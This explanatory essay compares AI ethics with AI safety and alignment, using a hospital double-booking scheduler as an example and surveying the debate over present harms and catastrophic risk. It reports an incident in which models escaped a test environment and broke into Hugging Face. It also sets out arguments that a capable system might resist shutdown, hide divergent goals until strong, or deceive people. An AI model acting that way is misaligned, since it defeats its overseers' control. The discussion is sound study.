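# Present Harm and Future Risk: Why AI Ethics Is Treated as Urgent, and What AI Safety and Alignment Ask

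## What AI ethics, AI safety and AI alignment each ask

AI ethics, AI safety and AI alignment are overlapping fields of research on the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does or might do, and how to prevent it. AI ethics studies what is right or wrong in how people build and use AI, including questions of fairness, privacy, accountability and power. AI safety aims to prevent harm from AI systems, especially unintended harm. AI alignment aims to make an AI system's decisions match what people intend or value. Researchers in all three fields warn against careless AI development, but since 2023 they have argued publicly over which problems should come first. Many who work on ethics point out that AI systems already help employers, hospitals and police forces decide whom to hire, treat and arrest, and they argue that the resulting wrongs should not get lower priority than predicted harms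 from more powerful machines. Many who work on safety reply that some harms would be so large that people must prepare for them before they occur.

"AI system" is a loose term in this argument. It can mean a statistical model that scores loan applicants, a chatbot that writes text on request, or an AI agent, which takes actions such as running programs or using websites to complete a task. Whether the system is in use matters more than which of these it is. A deployed system is an AI or automated system in real use, whose outputs affect people outside a test. A model that ranks made-up patients in a laboratory becomes a deployed system only when a hospital uses it to book real patients.

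### Harm, risk and what "speculative" means

Harm is damage that has occurred, and risk is the chance of damage that has not. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, bases its definitions on the same distinction and draws on a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm: injury or ill health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss counts as a hazard. Because the definition of an incident covers use as well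 as malfunction, a system can work exactly as its makers designed it and still cause one.

Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of probability and severity. Their example is a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if many people live nearby. An unlikely event can therefore rank very high. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as the certain death of a thousand people. Much of the disagreement between the fields starts with estimates of probability, because any figure for the worst outcomes attributed to AI would be a guess. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, and existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

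Critics often call such risks speculative. A speculative claim rests on a forecast or an argument rather than observed cases, but it may still be true. A risk can also stop being speculative as cases are observed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe risks at different stages in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons comes from testing rather than observed harm. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench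 measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

### One hospital scheduler

To see where the fields differ, suppose that a hospital clinic has four half-hour slots one morning, at 9:00, 9:30, 10:00 and 10:30. Patients often miss their appointments, so the hospital installs a scheduler, a program that estimates from past records how likely each patient is to attend and books two people into a slot when an absence is likely. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) explains that double-booking lets other patients get timely care in time that would otherwise be wasted, but causes delay and stress when both patients arrive.

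The clinic has five patients to place. The scheduler gives patients A and E a 90 per cent chance of attending. It gives B, C and D a 50 per cent chance because they have missed appointments before. They do hourly work and cannot always leave a shift. The layout below follows a worked example in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022). The probabilities and waits are invented, and they assume that every visit takes exactly half an hour and that who goes in first is random.

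| Slot | Patient | Estimated chance of attending | Average wait for a patient who does attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | 90% | none |
| 9:30 | B and C | 50% each | 7.5 minutes each |
| 10:00 | D | 50% | 7.5 minutes |
| 10:30 | E | 90% | 3.75 minutes |

The scheduler books B and C into the same slot because the chance that both will come is only 25 per cent. If it had paired A with E, the chance of a clash would have been 81 per cent. D has the next slot, and so is the first to be delayed if B and C both come. The arrangement is a success by the hospital's own measure. The doctor sees an average of 3.3 patients a morning, against 2.8 if the clinic had turned C away and booked the other four singly, and the session overruns only about one morning in nine.

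Patients B, C and D lose out on the days they turn up. Each of them waits half an hour a quarter of the time, perhaps without pay, and their average wait is four times that of A and E. They wait because of appointments they missed in the past, even though they did what the hospital asked of them that morning.

Suppose also that the hospital's rules forbid the scheduler to use race, income or home address, or to put more than two people in a slot, and require it to offer everyone an appointment. The scheduler follows them all. It needs only the record of past attendance, which carries much of the information the rules exclude. The number of filled slots went up, but poorer patients got worse service. That number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what matters, which here is care for those who need it.

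Real clinics have the same problem. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied a large specialty clinic in the United States where Black patients missed more appointments than others, which Shanklin and colleagues attribute largely to income. Standard scheduling methods made the Black patients in their data wait about 30 per cent longer. That figure comes from one clinic, but *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging*, an analysis of about 74,000 appointments at a children's hospital in Toronto, also found inequities associated with low income, as well as with language barriers.

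### The same scheduler under each question

Someone who works in AI ethics would ask whether it is right to run the clinic this way, and who is accountable for it. Is it fair that a patient who arrives on time is worse off because the software predicted that she would not? Accountability requires an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, answer for it and put it right, and B would have trouble finding one. The software company can say that its predictions are accurate, the booking clerk that she followed the screen, and the manager that he only set a target for filled slots. Shanklin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that US law restricted the use of data such as race in housing, lending and hiring, but not in healthcare.

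A safety researcher would look for harm that the hospital did not intend, including harm that builds up or appears only in unusual conditions. *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times* notes that long waits can discourage patients from attending later appointments. Each absence then lowers the patient's score and makes another double-booking more likely, so the scheduler helps to cause the absences it predicts. The predictions can also be wrong. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded 2.9 million predictions that a commercial attendance model made for 791,319 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York between May and December 2025. The model scored 0.646 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and for most hours of the day it overestimated the absence rate by 5 to 13 percentage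 points. Its accuracy fell further during heat waves, floods and winter storms. A clinic that relied on these predictions would double-book too often and make patients wait longer.

For a researcher in alignment, the issue is whether the scheduler's decisions match what people want, and the answer depends on which people. The scheduler matches the manager's instruction perfectly. It does not match what the manager would have said if someone had asked whether poorer patients should wait longest, and nobody asked the patients (what "human values" can mean when people want different things is a problem in its own right). The usual remedy in alignment is to repair the objective, the quantity that the program tries to make as large or as small as possible, and in this case the repair works rather well. Shanklin and colleagues compare four changes to a standard scheduler:

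- With no individual predictions at all, the gap between Black and other patients vanished, but the schedules were 14 per cent worse on the clinic's combined measure of waiting, idle time and overtime.
- When the predictions left out socio-economic data such as postcode and employment, a 10 per cent gap remained and the schedules were 4 per cent worse.
- An objective that protected whichever individuals could expect the longest wait, without reference to race, left an 8 per cent gap and also cost 4 per cent.
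- An objective that minimised the waiting of the racial group that could expect to wait longest left no significant gap, and cost 1 per cent.

So better engineering can remove most of the conflict between efficiency and fairness here. It cannot settle whether hospital software should take account of race, or whether the 1 per cent is worth accepting, which are the questions people in ethics raise. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco avoided the conflict another way, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*. They examined a model that came with the hospital's record-keeping software and used ethnicity and financial class among its inputs. They rebuilt it without personal characteristics but decided this was not enough, since a missed appointment may only show that a patient could not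 get off work. They then used the predictions solely to offer help to patients. Missed appointments in 12 clinics fell by an average of 9 per cent from the year before. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the help from other changes, but the example shows that a prediction need not lead to a double-booking.

### Two senses of "safety"

Whether the scheduler is a problem for AI safety depends on how broadly the term is used. In the broad sense, safety covers any harm from AI, including B's half-hour in the waiting room, bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. In the narrow sense, it covers only catastrophes, usually from systems more capable than today's. The scheduler falls outside the narrow sense because it would never kill millions of people.

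Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that many researchers define AI safety broadly when asked but use the narrow sense in practice, treating work on bias or privacy as marginal. Which sense people should adopt is a separate dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the definition matters because a field's boundaries affect who collaborates with whom, which projects get funded, and which experts politicians consult.

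The double meaning explains many exchanges in which each side thinks the other is being obtuse. The complaint that "AI safety ignores discrimination" is fair about much work in the narrow sense but makes little sense in the broad one. A minister who promises money for "AI safety" may mean studies of hospital software or studies of machines that evade human control, and listeners will assume whichever they expect. Even official documents can change scope. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they refer readers to other assessments, including a United Nations panel, for the broader concerns. But the 2026 edition still has chapters on scams, unreliable systems and the labour market, none of which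 need involve catastrophe, so its scope does not fully match either sense.

### How the fields grew apart

The worry behind alignment is older than most of the technology. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, published an article in *Science* on the moral consequences of automation. He wrote that if people start a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He had in mind machines that would act faster than their operators could react, but his warning also applies to the scheduler, which is slow and simple and which anybody could switch off.

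Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the modern field of AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people and the danger that such machines might end human life. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues gave the subject an engineering form in a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They were concerned with accidents in machine learning, the technique by which programs learn from data or from trial and error, and they wrote of "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Nothing in that phrase is limited to catastrophe. Their agenda had five problems:

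- avoiding side effects, meaning damage to things that the objective does not mention;
- avoiding reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the job;
- supervising a system when a person cannot afford to check every action;
- letting a system learn by trial and error without dangerous trials;
- coping with conditions that differ from those in the training data.

The longer waits of B, C and D are a side effect in this sense, and the New York model's trouble with storms is an example of the last problem.

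Ethics researchers built their own institutions soon afterwards. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in New York and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in New Orleans both met for the first time in February 2018, and they became the field's main venues. Roytburg and Miller describe the outlook of this work as socio-technical, meaning that it looks for the cause of a harm in institutions and their history as well as in code. A safety researcher would say that the clinic gave its scheduler the wrong objective, and an ethics researcher would add that the clinic had been failing poorer patients long before it bought the scheduler.

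The disagreement became a public quarrel in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Within days Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had earlier written a critique of large language models together, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, taking of data and concentration of power that were already happening. In May the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, joined many scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

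Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields. They classified the work using hand-picked keywords, with a language model as a second filter, so the result is better evidence of vocabulary and co-authorship than of what researchers believe. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

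### What is in dispute

Roytburg and Miller name a complaint on each side. Critics of safety research say that it draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Critics of ethics research say that calls for justice are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build. Behind these complaints lie several questions that evidence and argument can do something to answer:

- When money, skilled people and legislators' time are short, should harm that has already occurred come before harm that might be far worse but has not happened, and do people really have to choose?
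- How much damage have deployed systems done, and how much of it have investigators shown and not merely alleged?
- If engineers could make AI decisions match human values, would that have prevented the damage, or would it have left in place the kind of wrong that the scheduler does while obeying its instructions?
- Does talk of catastrophe in fact draw attention and money away from present problems?
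- Can legislation keep up with systems that change faster than parliaments can act, and how much can existing law do in the meantime?

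## The case for putting the harms of today's systems first

Some researchers and campaigners argue that scarce money, expertise and legislators' time should go first to people AI has already hurt. Among the best known are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, who became director of research at the institute Gebru later founded. Campaign groups and human rights lawyers have since argued for the same priority on somewhat different grounds. Bender rejects the common description of the argument as a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety. In an essay excerpted by OODA Loop, she objects that a schism divides something that was once whole, and calls the description ahistorical.

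### The reply to the pause letter

DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute that Gebru founded, published an early statement of the view on 31 March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. Gebru and Bender wrote it with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They had a particular reason to respond because, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the pause letter cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

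The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic images and text so that people can tell them from real ones. They objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language leads people to trust a chatbot's output too readily and shifts responsibility from companies to machines, and wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

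The four therefore argued that companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products put out. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not make the big decisions, but they did not want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. They wanted a say for migrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

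The letter treated the path of AI development as fixed, with only its speed open to choice. In their reply, Gebru and her co-authors saw AI development as a series of business decisions that regulation could change. A six-month pause would not have satisfied them, because the same companies would have gone on making those decisions afterward.

### How the argument runs

The argument begins with harms already on record. Hanna and Bender's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, in Scientific American, lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through the software that manages some workers. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since covered some of the same ground. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes software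 that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Evidence to a committee is weaker than a court's finding, and some cases are better established than others, but such systems are already in use, not merely forecast.

The case also holds that somebody is responsible for the harm. In *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026), Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, apply this point to an incident that many people took as a preview of runaway AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. News reports described a "rogue" agent and AI out of control, but Domino and Weedon point to the choices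 that people made. An independent investigation described several human decisions about the design and set-up of the test that contributed to the break-in, and OpenAI acknowledged that in May an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet. Domino and Weedon argue that once people treat risk as something inside a model, managing it becomes a job for the company's own experts, and questions of rights and accountability are left out.

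Assigning responsibility is harder in practice. The Joint Committee concluded that companies that develop AI have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy it, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot a problem. The same difficulty arose with the hospital scheduler. An investigator can usually find out who made which decision, but whether that person has to answer for it depends on the law.

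Many present harms have familiar remedies, such as disclosure, outside testing, compensation and withdrawal of the product. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, is developing tools for assessing how a system affects fundamental rights. It also studied language models during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that their safeguards against election misinformation did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. A company can act on such a finding. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses technology leaders of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws". The Joint Committee is less confident about those laws, calling the legal position in Britain patchy and confused, with gaps that will leave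 some people without redress.

Much of the argument's moral force comes from who is harmed. The Joint Committee found the risks particularly acute for groups that are already minoritised. Mitchell told Reuters in 2023 that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Her remark contains two reasons for priority: the people harmed are often badly off already, and they rarely had any say in whether the system was used on them. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, adds a third reason. On a rights-based view of ethics, benefits to other people cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

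Forecasts of catastrophe, by contrast, are hard to check. Loi and colleagues point out that expected value calculations work best with frequencies observed over repeated trials, as with coin flips. Estimates of when machines will match human abilities are experts' personal judgments about something that has never happened, even though they look like measurements. Hanna and Bender similarly complain that outsiders could not test OpenAI's research because the company would not release or even describe GPT-4's training data.

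Critics add that the forecasts serve the companies' interests. Loi and colleagues argue that concern about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains, costs a company nothing in the near term, because either the technology stays under control and profits continue, or it does not and profits no longer matter. In the podcast interview *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru told Duran (2026) that the coded message is that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warnings of extinction advertise the product's importance to investors.

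The argument about motive is weaker than the one about evidence. A company can profit from a true warning, and some of the people giving the warning have left the industry. Philip Ball, who is sceptical of them, reports in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Gebru's account is also hard to test, because it fits whether or not the companies list on the stock market. She told Duran that they had amplified the rhetoric ahead of their planned listings and were now using it as an excuse not to list.

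Some earlier statements of the argument have also held up poorly. Hanna and Bender wrote that language models cannot reason, and called the idea of machines going rogue a fantasy. The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can leave a test environment and attack a real company, though it does not show that AI could wipe out humanity. More recent versions of the argument do not depend on AI being weak. Loi and colleagues say that highly capable models already need urgent governance, and Domino and Weedon can accept everything that happened at Hugging Face and still ask who set up the test.

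### Three claims in one

People who put present harms first often claim that the ethical problems of AI are current, that current problems deserve priority, and that talk of future risk does damage. One can accept any of these claims without the others.

The problems are current only if deployed systems are wronging people now. Harm alone does not show this, because a patient can wait longer than others for a good reason. The wait becomes an ethical problem if it is unfair, or if nobody will explain it or put it right. Someone who expects a future catastrophe can accept this claim, because it is only about the present. It is the best supported of the three claims.

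The claim about priority also requires a real shortage, so that money or time spent on one problem is unavailable for the other, and a reason for ranking present harms higher. Supporters give two quite different reasons. Some think the catastrophe will not happen. Gebru told Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist", and Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* complains of science fiction risks "that will never materialize". Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, takes a milder line in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*. She does not find extinction credible, and asks why the debate centres on one future event when there is evidence to go on. If they are right, present harms clearly come first. But "never" is itself a forecast, and it is no easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe.

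Loi and colleagues give the other kind of reason. They say they take long-term risks seriously, and they accept that future people matter, but they reject a method of calculation that lets a small chance of extinction override every present duty. This position is harder to defend because it has to hold even if the danger is real.

The claim that talk of future risk does damage is a claim about cause and effect. It needs evidence that present harms would get more attention, money or regulation if people talked less about catastrophe. Critics have several mechanisms in mind:

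- Regulators may look in the wrong place. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes in Prospect that if regulation is built on a fantasy about the future, "we lose sight of where the real power lies".
- Companies may avoid blame. A writer in The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for something that absorbs responsibility until nobody holds it, and argues that a hypothetical superintelligence does this for the people who make AI today.
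- The public may lose its say. In a CNN interview that Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reported, Gebru warned that a debate about autonomous machines and rivalry between states leaves discrimination and opaque decisions in the background. If national security is the only frame, decisions about AI can leave public debate altogether.
- Believers may excuse present costs. According to TIME, Gebru and her colleague Émile Torres argue that the ideologies of some AI developers lead their followers to tolerate poverty and inequality if this makes a good long-term outcome slightly more likely.

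These mechanisms are all plausible, but that doesn't establish how large the effects are, or even their direction. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, but this isn't evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to people whom algorithms had wronged. The writer in The Contrarian concedes that the latest alarm has got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, which would help present victims if the resulting laws covered them. The claim about damage could therefore be false even if present harms deserve priority. It could also be true even if the danger is real, since people can exploit an accurate warning.

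### Better rules or refusal

People who put present harms first disagree about what to do with AI. One group wants institutions to govern it better. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the goal of AI risk management should be to prevent harm "on the ground". Testing a model alone cannot do this, because harm also comes from the people and organisations around the model, and the expertise needed to prevent it is often outside the company that built the model. In the hospital example, this approach would mean assessing the scheduler together with the booking clerks, the clinic's targets and the patients who cannot leave a shift. The Joint Committee and AlgorithmWatch, which assume that a well-governed system can be acceptable, also belong to this group.

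Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, think this middle ground is untenable. Decca Muldowney is a journalist who has been writer-in-residence at DAIR. They describe six things that tend to happen when someone acknowledges the harms of AI but wants to keep room for responsible use:

- The person hears criticism of the technology as criticism of its users.
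- They point to real unmet needs, such as access to health advice, as if the need proved that the product meets it.
- They accuse critics of hypocrisy for eating meat or taking flights.
- They complain that strong statements will put other people off.
- They cite scientific successes attributed to AI without knowing which technology the scientists used.
- They believe that they personally can use a dangerous tool safely.

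Most of the list is about how people argue, and people can argue badly for a sound position. The points about unmet needs and personal safety have more substance. A shortage of doctors does not mean that a chatbot gives good medical advice, and people who say they check every output are judging their own carefulness. Bender and Muldowney's deeper objection is that the middle ground requires people to defend the companies, which the two regard as clearly bad actors.

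Bender and Muldowney suggest leaving it by no longer treating "AI" as one thing. UW Tech Policy Lab (2026) also quotes Bender as saying that the term "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies". Optical character recognition, which turns images of text into searchable text, is useful to researchers and journalists and existed long before chatbots. Someone can value it without defending chatbots. Bender and Muldowney then ask people to work out what need they are trying to meet, what evidence there is that the tool works as advertised, and how else they might meet the need.

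This makes their position less absolute than it first appears. Their questions apply to the hospital scheduler, even though objections to chatbot companies do not automatically apply to it. A clinic that asked what need it was meeting might do as the San Francisco researchers did and use the predictions only to offer patients help.

Others go further than asking for better rules. In *For AI to work for us, it will have to stop pretending*, Kamran (2026), a human rights advocate, doubts that AI can ever be ethical, after years of watching technology companies promise to do better. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*, reports that Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, told a civil rights conference that the problem goes beyond a handful of discriminatory tools and is "a fundamentally corrupt ideology of power and governance". Advocates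 writing for Just Security call for a "neo-Luddite" approach, named after the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century.

The split matters for priority because the two groups would judge success differently. If a law required the scheduler's makers to publish its error rates, the reformers would see progress, while someone who thinks the whole enterprise serves the powerful might worry that the law had made it respectable.

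### From "current" to "first"

Even if these harms are real, those responsible are identifiable and remedies exist, it does not follow that the harms should come first. The obvious objection is that priority depends on how large a harm is and what people can do about it, not on when it occurs. A city that spent its whole budget on this year's potholes and nothing on a weakening dam would have its priorities wrong, even though the dam had not yet failed.

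Estimates of AI risk make the objection pressing. Ball reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. With more than eight billion people alive, that implies an expected toll of more than 800 million deaths. No recorded harm from deployed systems comes near that toll. Even if Hubinger's figure were a thousand times too high, the expected toll would be more than 800,000.

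Loi and colleagues direct much of their criticism at longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They object that multiplying even a 1 per cent chance by virtually endless future generations will swamp any present concern. That is a fair criticism of the method, but the size of a possible catastrophe is an objection to putting present harms first even if we count only people alive today.

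Their appeal to rights is more relevant, though it does not settle the matter either. If patient B has a right to fair treatment, the hospital may not treat her unfairly merely because others would benefit. But her right does not determine whether a legislature with one free week should spend it on hospital software or on a danger to everyone's lives, since the people in danger have rights too.

The second half of the objection, about what people can do, supports putting today's harms first. Shanklin and colleagues could measure the loss from removing the racial gap in waiting times, and it was small. Nobody can say by how much a given research project would lower the chance of extinction. On Hubinger's figure, a project that reduced the risk by one part in a million would save about 800 lives in expectation, which would make it a very good use of money. But the project might equally do nothing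 or make matters worse, and nobody could measure which. Someone who cares only about the size of a harm and the results of addressing it can still have a good reason to fund the remedy known to work.

Defenders of putting present harms first have three further replies. The first is that harms compound, as they can when the scheduler's long waits discourage patients from coming back. Loi and colleagues describe a similar process in whole societies: human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can no longer deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI. If they are right, protecting rights now would also help prevent catastrophe. But they acknowledge that part of this argument needs empirical research, and because it is a long-range forecast, their own complaint about false certainty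 could be made against it.

The second reply is that decisions about today's systems set precedents. They settle who pays, who may inspect and whose complaints count, and those arrangements tend to stay in place when the technology changes. If developers can use contracts to leave employers liable for faulty hiring software, they will probably try the same with AI agents that move money or run infrastructure. Domino and Weedon argue that vocabulary has a similar effect, because a classification of risks determines which problems people can recognise and where they look for solutions. They also describe how in June 2026 the United States, citing national security, used an export control directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest model. The government had no settled procedure, gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and later lifted the restrictions. This reply is stronger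 than the one about compounding because it does not depend on a long chain of events, although legislators can change a bad precedent if they notice it in time.

The third reply is that people can only use remedies later if they learn to use them now. Loi and colleagues want today's decisions to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". An inspectorate that has never obtained training records from the maker of a hospital scheduling system is unlikely to get them quickly from the maker of a far more powerful system. Its staff need practice reading such records, and courts need cases to work out what developers owe the public.

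Not every remedy for present harms would help with future risks, however. Compensation can help a patient who has waited too long or a worker whose wages the software cut, but not people killed in a catastrophe. The skills and powers that would carry over are those that work before harm occurs, such as obtaining records, testing a system before release and having the authority to switch it off. On this reasoning, the case for priority is strongest for present harms whose remedies build these skills and powers. For a harm that a one-off payment would put right, the case has to rest on the size of the harm or the rights of the person who suffered it.

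## The case for preparing against severe harms before they happen

People who want governments to prepare for an AI catastrophe argue that some harms could not be repaired or compensated for afterward. Safeguards also take years to develop, they say, so a government that waits for proof of the danger may not get it until the damage is happening. Several prominent AI researchers hold this view, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize, thinks the fear is misplaced. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard university textbook on AI, supports preparing early. So does Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who now runs Anthropic, a company that sells the kind of system he warns about.

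People can hold this view without denying present harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes Hinton as saying that the replacement of humans by smarter machines is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that these "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres later quoted the remark without its last 14 words, which contained that concession.

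### Warning time and preparation time

If a safeguard takes five years to develop, and clear evidence of a danger appears two years before the danger itself, a government that waits for the evidence before starting work faces the danger for three years without protection. If the harm is longer waits at a clinic, patients put up with three bad years and then the waits fall. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be nobody left to protect. These numbers are invented, but much of the dispute is about how long safeguards would take to develop and how much warning there would be.

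Estimates of how long it would take to develop safeguards vary widely. Häggström wrote in 2024 that nobody had presented a convincing plan for aligning an AI much more capable than people, although the leading companies were working on one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

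Some of the delay would be political. No company or country wants to slow down alone while its rivals carry on, so even a finished safeguard may go unused until the rivals reach an agreement, and agreements between rival states also take years.

The length of the warning is just as contested. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, expect a long one. They are three academics and a Google vice-president, and they argue that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials. To do without people, an AI would first need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Robotics lags well behind software, and each step would need human decisions. They call the steps "checkpoints", where people could notice the danger and intervene. If they are right, governments can deal with today's problems now and still have time for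 the larger one.

Supporters of early preparation expect less warning partly because AI is advancing quickly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He now believes AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Supporters also argue that a dangerous system might not need robots, because it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Richards and colleagues reply that the best defence is to protect people from existing scams and manipulation, which also addresses present harm.

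The third reason is that a machine might hide what it was doing. This would undermine checkpoints more than the other two, because officials can act at a checkpoint only if they can see that something has reached it. This reason also depends on a longer argument about what goals a capable machine would be likely to have.

### Why a capable machine might be dangerous

Häggström's argument has three premises: (1) it is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at the skills that matter for taking over the world; (2) people could build it fairly soon; and (3) unless they make sure its goals match human values, it may develop quite different goals and put them before human welfare.

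Häggström supports the first premise by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence through crude trial and error. It would be strange if that process had reached the highest level possible. The second premise is a forecast, and such forecasts have changed considerably. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared trends in computing with the capacity of the human brain and estimated a median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024, Häggström says, many estimates had fallen to less than ten years.

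The third premise draws on work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who distinguished a system's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, from instrumental goals, which help it to get there. They made two claims:

- Almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. A version of the hospital scheduler that was far cleverer than its makers would not for that reason care about patients. It might just be extraordinarily good at filling slots.
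- Most final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals. Whatever a system is trying to do, it will usually do it better if it stays switched on, has more resources and keeps its goal unchanged. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead.

The second claim implies that a system whose goals differed from its makers' would do better to hide the difference and behave well until it was so strong that their objections no longer mattered.

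One philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, since a machine could understand human morality without being motivated by it. Richards and colleagues make a more practical objection. A superintelligent AI would presumably recognise that it needs people, much as people need plants that produce oxygen, and so would try to preserve them. This is reassuring only while the dependence lasts, so the checkpoints still matter.

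Häggström accepts that nobody has strictly proved the third premise. It is an inference about machines that do not yet exist, and it is less well supported than the first premise, which requires only that human brains are not the best possible. But the view that governments should prepare depends only on the third premise being likely enough to justify the cost.

### From a pause letter to "pacing"

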